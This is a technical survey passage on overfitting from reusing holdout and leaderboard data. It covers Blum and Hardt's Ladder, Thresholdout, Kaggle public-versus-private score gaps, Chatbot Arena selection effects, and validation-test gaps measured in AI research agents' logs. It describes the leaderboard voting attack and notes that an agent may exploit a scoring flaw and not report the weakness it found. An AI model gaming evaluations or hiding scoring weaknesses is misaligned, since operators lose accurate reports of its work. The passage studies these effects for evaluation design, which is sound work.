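The analysis so far assumes that the agent writes its whole list of candidates before testing any of them. Under this assumption, the possible error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, can be applied to each candidate in turn to show that, with 95% probability, 100 candidates tested on 512 cases all score within 9 points of their true accuracy. This bound covers all the candidates at once, so it is wider than the typical error.

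An agent that writes each candidate after seeing the earlier scores can do far worse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a public leaderboard that needs only the scores. The attacker has to guess a hidden list of yes-or-no labels and starts by submitting many random lists. About half of them score above 50% by chance. The attacker keeps those and, for each test case, takes a majority vote among them.

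Each kept list does slightly better than a coin toss on the visible cases, and the vote combines these advantages. With k queries and n visible cases, the final list's score on those cases exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), as long as k is not too large compared with n. Its expected score on any other cases is still 50%.

With 512 visible cases, the attacker would score about 60% after 100 queries and 78% after 1,000, according to a normal approximation. The luckiest random list would score only about 55% and 57%, because it doesn't combine the earlier answers.

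This attack works only if the agent can submit any predictions it likes, but a similar error can happen by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of the same size. She keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label is large enough in both sets and has the same sign, then combines the 500 strongest into one vote. The classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The score is too high because she had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes, a step that looks like good practice.

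### Holdout sets that reveal less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. Their reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, handles a query as follows:

1. It computes the requested average, such as a model's accuracy, on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
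3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from an "overfitting budget".
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns little about individual examples and can't tailor a model to them. In the simulation with meaningless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

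The method can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, as long as the number that exceed the threshold grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit on "bad" hypotheses as the method's main restriction. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² queries of this kind from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

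These limits describe growth rates, and the constants are very large. With 100 queries, an allowed error of five points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, the main theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings needed for the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used more permissive ones in their simulation.

A research agent could also use up the budget because a large neural network may score far better on its training data than on other data, so nearly every query could exceed the threshold. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training score. An agent's own validation split would be a natural choice.

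Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, reveals even less. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if that score beats the previous best by more than the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant can't tell whether a failed submission was slightly better or much worse.

The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. With a step of one point, the best score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are, and every other answer repeats the previous one. There are therefore relatively few possible sequences, and so relatively few candidates that could result from them. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of these candidates.

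The table gives the error in the best published score for k submissions and n cases, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Growth of the error |
|---|---|
| Publishing every score precisely, under attack | At least √(k/n) |
| The Ladder, worst case | At most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Any method, even with candidates fixed in advance | At least √(log k/n) |

The Ladder does this with a narrower guarantee than Thresholdout's. It guarantees only that the best score is accurate, which is enough for a leaderboard and probably for an agent that keeps or discards edits. But the guarantee is loose at the size of many proxies. With 512 cases and 100 submissions, the error bound is about 42 points even with the best step size, compared with 9 points if the list of submissions is fixed in advance.

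Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The test is lenient, and they describe it as a heuristic, but in their simulations the published score stayed close to the true score under the voting attack. A version that reports only whether a candidate beat the best so far has tighter error bounds. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate an error of at most 4.7 points for 5,000 cases, 50 queries and seven improvements.

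*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting idea to a self-improving agent. Its method, REUSE, tests several proposed changes in each round on a fixed evaluation set and reports to the agent only which change, if any, it accepted. REUSE aims to ensure, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement. For a 95% target, it divides the 5% allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise under any possible history of decisions.

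With eight candidates per round, this division reduces the error allowance for each comparison from 0.0016 in the first round to less than one in a trillion by round 100, after two accepted changes. If candidates disagree on 10% of 2,000 test cases, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points to 5.5. Most real gains late in a search are small, so REUSE would reject nearly all of them.

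### Why the damage is usually smaller

Sun and colleagues also measured how much ordinary selection overstates progress. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same evaluation set. The researchers estimated the true improvement on another 50,000 examples that no method could access. The simplest rule accepted each round's best change if it raised the score.

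Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, this rule overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points on average, with a standard error of 0.11. With 10,000 examples the overstatement was 0.15 points, which fits the square-root rule's prediction of about 0.19. For comparison, if 1,600 independent candidates all had a true accuracy of 95%, the best score on 2,000 examples would be about 1.6 points too high by chance, and more at lower accuracies.

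Sun and colleagues attribute the overstatement to adaptive overfitting, but their measure doesn't separate it from ordinary selection optimism. Together, the two effects came to less than half a point, while the true improvement was about 7 points.

Individual steps were less reliable. With the simple rule, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no true improvement. REUSE accepted no such changes, yet its final true improvement was 7.02 points, against 7.04 for the simple rule, so the false steps apparently did little harm to the final result. A strict test is therefore more valuable to someone who needs to know that a particular change works than to someone who only wants a good final model. These results come from one small classification task, and the changes covered only the type of model, its settings and the preparation of its data.

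There are several explanations for why honest reuse does so much less harm than the voting attack. Bertran and colleagues review three from earlier work:

- Models that people submit in practice tend to make similar predictions, which reduces the number of meaningfully different candidates.
- In tasks with many classes, an attacker has more uncertainty about each label and can create less bias with the same number of queries.
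- Analysts may have habits, such as relying mostly on recent results, that keep them from combining all earlier answers as an attacker would.

They add that a successful recipe often fits into a very short description, which leaves little room for details about individual test cases. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Someone who uses the holdout set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes exact scores.

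These explanations describe typical behavior and may not hold for an agent that behaves differently. Bertran and colleagues also cite a large reanalysis of hyperparameter searches, in which overfitting to the validation score was common and usually mild but sometimes led to a worse model than the default settings.

### When stronger selection stops helping

Comparing more candidates makes selection stronger, but it also increases the risk described by Goodhart's law, best known in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model as above, in which the measure equals the true goal plus an error, to analyze what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the candidates with the very highest measured values.

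How well a proxy identifies good candidates depends on how often very large errors occur. The probability of an error falls very quickly with its size if errors follow a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but slowly if the distribution is heavy-tailed, in which case a few errors are enormous. A candidate can get a very high score by being very good or by having a very large error in its favor, and whichever is more common will account for most of the top scores.

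If quality and error are both normally distributed, stronger selection keeps helping. In the reward-model example, the real gain rises from 2.6 points with 16 candidates to 3.6 with 100 and 4.7 with 1,000, always 52% of the apparent gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero, but very slowly. This makes the finalists harder to rank, but it doesn't mean they are getting worse.

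The gain can stop with other distributions. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises at first and then stays constant as the measure increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the correlation between the measure and the goal becomes negative among the top candidates, so pushing the measure higher lowers the goal. This can happen if large errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's.

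A high overall correlation gives little protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can then be counterproductive, even at a correlation of 0.99. With normal errors and the same correlation, the corresponding limit is about one candidate in 50 billion.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, in many cases with heavy-tailed errors, optimizing a proxy as far as possible gives a result no better than not optimizing at all. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. It gives an example in which worse candidates tend to have larger errors and the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy reaches its maximum.

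In an honest search with candidates fixed in advance, sampling error on a proxy such as the 512 pairs is light-tailed, because it is an average of many small, bounded errors. Stronger selection should then help less and less, but do no harm on average. The danger comes from other kinds of error, such as a flaw in the scoring code that affects very few candidates but can give each of them a perfect score. A percentage can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it stops at 100, but a rare error of 30 points has much the same effect.

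Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger such a flaw and has a true accuracy of 70%. The others vary around 75% as before, and the agent always submits the highest scorer.

| Candidates compared | Expected true accuracy without the flaw | Expected true accuracy with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| 100 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 79.7 | 73.6 |
| 10,000 | 80.6 | 70.0 |

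With the flaw, comparing 100 candidates is slightly better than comparing 16, but comparing 1,000 is worse than submitting a candidate at random. An agent that learns from its scores could do this badly after fewer candidates, because after one perfect score it would write more candidates like that one. A designer is unlikely to find the flaw by checking the proxy against the final metric on a few ordinary candidates, since there is a 95% chance that even a sample of 50 includes none that trigger it.

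## What human competitions and rebuilt test sets showed

For every submission, including losing ones, Kaggle stores both the score the entrant could see and the score that decided the contest. Most agent benchmarks lack such records. Researchers can use Kaggle's records to measure how much harm honest tuning to a visible score does.

### Two leaderboards from one test set

Kaggle entrants download the whole test set without its labels and submit a prediction for every example. Kaggle divides the examples at random into a public part and a private part, and entrants aren't supposed to know which examples are in which part. The server scores each submission on both parts. Until the deadline, it shows only the public score, which is a fresh-sample proxy for the private score that decides the ranking.

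In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy, and plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In all but one of the 34, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. If entrants had only been fitting the public examples, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stayed flat.

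Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the top 10%. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the public and private scores differed by about one point at most. One of the four was a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public examples. With that many queries, the voting attack could score about 94% on a set of yes-or-no labels of the same size, but the contest's top entrants did slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones.

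Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. Each team's first submission came closest to what chance predicts, and the top 10% were furthest from it, which suggests some real overfitting. But with 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is unlikely to be chance, so the effect can be real but too small to matter. They conclude that there was little to no sign of adaptive overfitting and question whether limiting test set reuse makes results more reliable.

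### Competitions where the public score misled

In five of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private accuracy was more than about two points. Roelofs and colleagues list these five in an appendix, along with 14 competitions that used other metrics and where the two scores matched less closely than usual. They traced the mismatch in most of these 19 competitions to a problem with the test data.

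| Problem | Competitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants could tell the two parts apart, or organizers released test data in stages | 8 | Public and private data came in separate files |
| Public and private data not drawn alike | 6 | Organizers apparently divided donation requests by date |
| Very small test set | 3 | 90 public and 210 private examples |
| Other | 2 | Organizers released a second test set by accident |

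Roelofs and colleagues treat these cases, about one competition in six, as outliers because they were studying adaptive overfitting, and a badly divided test set is a different problem. But a benchmark designer who wants to know whether a visible score predicts the final one has to count them.

Chance may explain much of the trouble with small test sets. One competition had 209 public and 209 private examples. A submission that is 75% accurate overall will typically have scores about 4 percentage points apart on the two sets. All entrants are scored on the same split, so their gaps tend to go in the same direction and don't average out. With 10,000 examples split equally, the typical gap is about 0.9 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, although they say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

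The number of examples can also be misleading. A competition on decoding brain activity had about 4,000 test recordings, but they came from only seven people, and the organizers split the recordings by person. A model could do well on the people in the public part and badly on the others.

Even a small gap between public and private scores can change who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, much as a research agent does. It came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Eighth is still a very good result in a contest that size, so the public score helped identify strong teams but did not identify the best one.

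Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because submissions with nearly equal scores can swap places through noise alone. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that public scores were a very good guide to the private ranking. The scores support this for submissions that are far apart, but the study didn't measure how well public scores predicted the order of the leaders.

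*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, concludes instead that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its plots include the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. A faulty split of the test data is most likely in those competitions, so they don't overturn the earlier result.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers had been tuning models to the same published CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years, without a private leaderboard of this kind. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the models on new images. They returned to the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. AI4AI-Bench uses the new ImageNet set, now known as ImageNet-V2, for its image-classifier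 task.

All the models did worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The table gives some of the results.

| Data set | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
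| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Choosing the top model on the old images would have given a selection gap of zero on the new CIFAR-10 images and less than 0.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The old scores were therefore very good for choosing a model, even though they were poor predictors of how high the new scores would be.

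Recht and colleagues argue that overfitting probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so if overfitting were the cause, gains on the old images should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

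Recht and colleagues think the images in their rebuilt ImageNet test set are slightly harder than the originals. They asked at least ten crowd workers per image whether it showed a given object. When they selected new images to match the originals' share of yes answers, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they selected the images with the highest shares, it was 2.1 points higher. Both new sets came from the same source and had correct labels, so a detail of how designers filter a data set can change scores by almost 14 points.

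The experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Models that make the same mistakes

One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that the models are similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong on the same image. Among 66 well-known models, this happened for 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

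The models therefore disagree on 15% of images, whereas independent models would disagree on 38%. As with similar reward models, this reduces how much the winner gains from luck. Among equally good models, that gain falls to about 63% of what it would be if the models were independent.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models chosen in advance, and accounting for similarity between models allows about four times as many. For a given number of models, though, accounting for similarity only slightly reduces the possible error, because error grows so slowly with the number of models. Assuming that models agree on the easy images and make independent mistakes on the rest raises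 the limit to about 100 million, but the real models don't quite fit this stronger assumption.

Models from automated searches were also very similar. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searched for good network designs on CIFAR-10 and used earlier results to decide what to try next. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an agent's working loop. Twenty designs picked at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of images. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 94%.

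### A good score in the wrong rooms

*On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022), by Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, reported a very different result on ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written instructions to do household tasks. ALFRED has a validation set and a test set that use different rooms from the training data and from each other. Researchers can use the validation set freely but can submit to the test server only once a week.

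Kim and colleagues chose their model by its success rate in the unseen validation rooms, then compared it with two earlier models.

| Model | Unseen validation rooms (%) | Unseen test rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8 | 8.57 |
| ABP | 12.55 | 15.43 |
| LWIT | 9.70 | 8.37 |

Choosing by the validation score would have given a selection gap of almost 7 points. Noise may explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues found that success rates varied by about 3 points when they trained the same type of model with different random seeds, so their 1.25-point lead over ABP on the validation rooms wasn't good evidence that their model was better. But noise doesn't easily explain why their model did so much worse in the test rooms.

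Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices had come to suit the particular validation rooms. Many instructions carried out in a few rooms give few independent cases, as with the seven people in the brain-activity competition. The validation set with familiar rooms would have been a better guide, since ABP scored higher on it, but with only three models this could be a coincidence.

They also point out that researchers who get a bad test result usually keep changing the model until the result improves, and rarely publish the failure. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had mostly been successful enough to publish, so the ImageNet results leave out failures that never reached a paper.

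### Picking the best of many on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for chat models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the operators calculate each model's score from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and then released one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

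If a company chooses the version with the most favorable votes and those votes also count towards its published score, the proxy and the final metric are the same, and the published score is biased upward by the selection. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

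The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

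The operators' figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. If 50 equally good models each get 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the best score will be about 14 points too high on average, or slightly less if there are ties. When the versions really differ, the company also gains by finding a better one, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, replied to an earlier statement from the operators that they had missed the main problem. He said companies could publish only their best result, which also hides useful information about how good their models usually are.

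If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes remove the luck from the score because they weren't used to choose the model. They don't help if the company has adapted its model to the kinds of questions Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

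They also trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would react. MMLU also measures something quite different from chat, so the lack of a gain there doesn't prove that the improvement on ArenaHard was only overfitting.

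### What may be different for agents

The Kaggle results give good reason to trust a proxy when its data and the final data are random parts of the same large set. Many agents work with much less data. The reward-model proxy in AI4AI-Bench has 512 pairs, and the image-generation proxy has 64 images. The Kaggle results also provide little evidence about proxies that measure something different from the final metric.

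Agents can also make far more queries than human entrants. At five submissions a day, a Kaggle entrant would need about 20 years to make the 38,000 queries that one AI4AI-Bench agent could make in four hours. The busiest competition in the Kaggle study had 132,097 submissions, but these came from many teams, and each team learned mostly from its own scores. Even far fewer queries can risk overfitting if the test set is small. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

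Similarity between an agent's candidates probably helps limit overfitting, but similar candidates can share flaws as well as correct answers. If several agents use the same language model, they may all produce the same bad idea, so agreement between their runs would be weak evidence that the idea works.

Human entrants exploited weaknesses in the scoring too. Roelofs and colleagues found that some took advantage of differences between the public and private data. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the labeled test data on a public website, and the organizers then released a second test set. Roelofs and colleagues could often identify such problems years later because entrants had discussed them on Kaggle's forums. An agent may not report a weakness it finds, so its operators have to look for signs of it in the logs and the submitted code.

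## Gaps measured in the logs of research agents

An agent's log shows the score behind each of its decisions. If researchers also keep the code the agent wrote, they can compute the sealed scores afterwards and see where the visible scores led the agent to a worse choice. Most studies that do this use visible and sealed data of the same kind, so disagreement between the two scores rarely means that the proxy measures the wrong thing.

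### What agents lose in the final choice

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents lose when they choose their submission by validation score. They ran the search program AIRA-dojo on Kaggle competitions from *MLE-bench*, where the agents measured and reported their own validation scores. They compared this with an "oracle" that picks the candidate with the best test score. The oracle raised the medal rate, the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal on Kaggle, by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to the summary in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

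The oracle never does worse than the agent's own choice, so this increase means that in about one run in ten, the agent had already written a solution that would have won a medal but submitted one that didn't.

This selection gap is counted in medals, so its size is hard to interpret, because a candidate just below the bronze threshold and one far below it both count as failures. The oracle also benefits from luck, because it chooses by the same test score that decides the medal. If a run produced 50 equally good candidates with test scores scattered around the threshold, the oracle's pick would usually earn a medal, even though no validation score could have predicted which candidates would pass. Choosing on one half of the test data and scoring on the other half would remove this advantage.

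In another way, the comparison may understate the harm from a poor proxy, because it changes only the last decision, after validation scores have guided the search. An agent guided by a better proxy might have written better candidates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to noisy evaluation, based on their own experiment.

An agent can also, for reasons unrelated to the proxy, end a run with a worse solution than it had earlier. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 756 runs by seven models on 36 tasks. They compared each final score with the best score from any step of the same run, using the task's own scoring program for both. The final score averaged between 80% and 99% of the best score, depending on the model. AIRA-dojo avoids this loss by keeping every candidate and choosing among them automatically.

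### How often validation orders two solutions correctly

A medal rate reflects only the final choice, but an agent also compares candidates throughout its search. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, measured how reliable these comparisons are. They collected 1,329 working solutions to 26 *MLE-bench* tasks, written by the agents AIDE and AutoMind using the language models DeepSeek-V3.1 and o3-mini. They removed duplicates and limited the number of solutions that used the most common methods, which left 895. They then paired solutions to the same task and dropped ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438.

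The solution with the higher validation score also had the higher test score in 72.2% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The validation scores came from splits that the solutions made within their own training data.

Zheng and colleagues also gave language models the two programs and a description of the data, and asked them to pick the better solution without running anything. The best model was right in 61.5% of pairs. Running the code, which can take hours, improved on guessing by about twice as much as reading it did.

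The 72.2% figure can be converted into a rough correlation. If validation and test scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ,

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

which gives ρ = 0.64. Under the same assumptions as in the reward-model example, an agent that chooses by such a proxy gets about 64% of the gain it would get from a perfect one, regardless of how many candidates it compares. This is only approximate, because the pairs come from 26 tasks and the correlation probably varies between them.

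Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data, but they didn't test either explanation. Sampling noise alone could produce a similar figure. In the reward-model example, accuracy on the 512 visible pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with true accuracy, with no overfitting and no difference in the data. By the same formula, that proxy would order about 76% of candidate pairs correctly.

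The number of pairs also makes the result look more precise than it is. Each solution appears in about 41 pairs on average, so a single solution with a misleading validation score can cause dozens of errors.

It isn't clear whether an agent's own comparisons would be more or less reliable. Dropping ambiguous pairs and limiting similar solutions probably made the pairs easier to order than candidates late in a search, which may differ by one edit. But the two solutions in a pair may have split their training data differently, which adds noise that a shared validation set would partly cancel.

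Choosing the best of several candidates is harder than ordering two. Zheng and colleagues showed this for the language model's judgments on a smaller set of solutions. The model ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly but picked the best of five only 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They didn't repeat this test with validation scores, which should do better but would also become less reliable with more candidates.

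### Signed, absolute and relative gaps

Other studies measure how far apart the two scores are. If V is a candidate's visible score and T is its sealed score, and higher is better for both, the gap can be written in three ways:

signed gap = V − T

absolute gap = |V − T|

relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

A candidate that scores 74 on validation and 66 on the test has a signed gap of 8, an absolute gap of 8 and a relative gap of 10.8%. If a candidate from another run scores 66 on validation and 74 on the test, its signed gap is −8 and its absolute gap is 8. The signed gap averages zero over the two runs, and the absolute gap averages 8. The average signed gap therefore shows whether validation scores are systematically too high, while the average absolute gap shows how much the two scores typically differ in either direction.

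Zou and colleagues applied the first two measures in *FML-bench*, using improvements over the baseline instead of raw scores. When higher is better, the improvement is

p̂ = max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|)

where p_best and p_worst are the best and worst possible scores. For accuracy, an improvement of 0.03 means three percentage points. Three tasks have no natural worst score, so the researchers use the baseline in its place.

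The paper tests six agents, which all use GPT-5.4 but have different search strategies. Each agent ran three times on each of the 18 tasks, for 324 runs. All runs used the benchmark's own split between validation and test data. The paper defines both the signed and the absolute gap but gives only the absolute gap for each agent. It also separates the nine tasks where edits tended to bring large gains from the nine where gains were sparse.

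| Agent | Search strategy | Mean test improvement | Absolute gap, all tasks | Absolute gap, large-gain tasks | Absolute gap, sparse-gain tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas in turn | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| AIDE | Tree search with repairs | 0.178 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
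| Autoresearch | Keeps any edit that helps | 0.192 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.014 |

The average gap is between 13% and 30% of the average test improvement, depending on the agent, which is good agreement for most purposes. The agreement looks much worse for Autoresearch, the version of Karpathy's loop in this comparison, on the nine sparse-gain tasks. Its average gap there was 0.023, about two-thirds of its average test improvement of 0.035.

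Autoresearch's search rule may explain the gap, because lucky edits can accumulate when real gains are rare. Zou and colleagues guard against this problem in another agent, AdaptiveSearch, which ignores very small gains when it decides whether its search has stalled. But the table can't confirm this explanation, because the absolute gap doesn't show whether Autoresearch's validation scores were usually too high.

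The formula can also understate the gap, because it counts any result worse than the baseline as zero. If a candidate gains 5 points on validation and loses 10 on the test, its recorded gap is 5 points instead of 15.

Zou and colleagues also checked whether runs with larger gaps had worse test results. Across all runs, the rank correlation between gap and test result was +0.10 (not statistically significant). On the sparse-gain tasks it was −0.18, so larger gaps went with slightly worse results. This is weak evidence that overfitting did harm, because the gap is calculated using the test score, so a low score makes the gap larger whatever its cause.

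Bespoke Labs use the relative gap in *AutoResearchExam*. For each language model, they average the validation AUARC (time-averaged reward) over the tasks to get V, and the hidden AUARC to get T. They calculate the uncertainty by resampling the tasks. The models they test include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A relative gap lets researchers compare models with very different rewards, but it tends to make weak models look worse. Suppose a task has a baseline accuracy of 50% and a reference solution with 80%, which earns a reward of 0.5. Two agents each score two percentage points lower on the hidden test than on validation. The agent that drops from 90% to 88% gets rewards of 0.637 and 0.609 by the benchmark's formula, a relative gap of 4%. The agent that drops from 60% to 58% gets 0.196 and 0.160, a relative gap of 18%.

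### Why a gap alone does not show overfitting

Zou and colleagues interpret a positive signed gap as overfitting to the validation score, and a negative one as a sign that the test data is harder. But Bespoke Labs warn that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, as the invented run below shows.

| Candidate | Validation score | Sealed test score | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged baseline | 60 | 55 | 5 |
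| First candidate the agent wrote | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| Candidate with the best validation score | 74 | 66 | 8 |

The winning candidate has a gap of 8 points. The baseline, which nobody tuned to this validation set, has a gap of 5 points, and so does the agent's first candidate, which the agent wrote before it saw any score except the baseline's. A harder test set could explain these 5 points. The remaining 3 points could be selection optimism, which was about as large for the best of the 16 equally good reward models. The agent may also have overfitted adaptively, but the gaps in this table can be explained without it.

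A harder test can also move the signed gap in either direction. If the gap uses raw scores, a harder test lowers T and makes the gap larger, the opposite of Zou and colleagues' interpretation. If it uses improvements over a baseline measured on both sets, the result depends on how many points the baseline loses on the test. The gap stays the same if the agent's version loses as many points as the baseline, but becomes negative if the baseline loses more, because the agent's improvement is then larger on the test. Leads on the old CIFAR-10 images grew in this way on Recht and colleagues' harder new images.

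Noise alone also produces an absolute gap, as in the Kaggle competitions with small test sets. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, validation and test sets of 265 examples each would give an average gap of about 3 points, about the size of the gaps in *FML-bench*. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of both data sets and the scores of an unselected candidate.

### Hidden scores over the course of a run

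A series of scores from the same run is more informative than a single gap. If the hidden test is simply harder, the visible and hidden scores should still tend to rise together, as in the Kaggle competitions, whereas growing overfitting would make the hidden score level off or fall.

Bespoke Labs plot the validation and hidden scores for one run, in which Claude Fable 5.1 tried to speed up text generation on CPUs. At one point the hidden score fell even though the validation score had just reached a new high. Bespoke Labs present this as a sign of possible overfitting.

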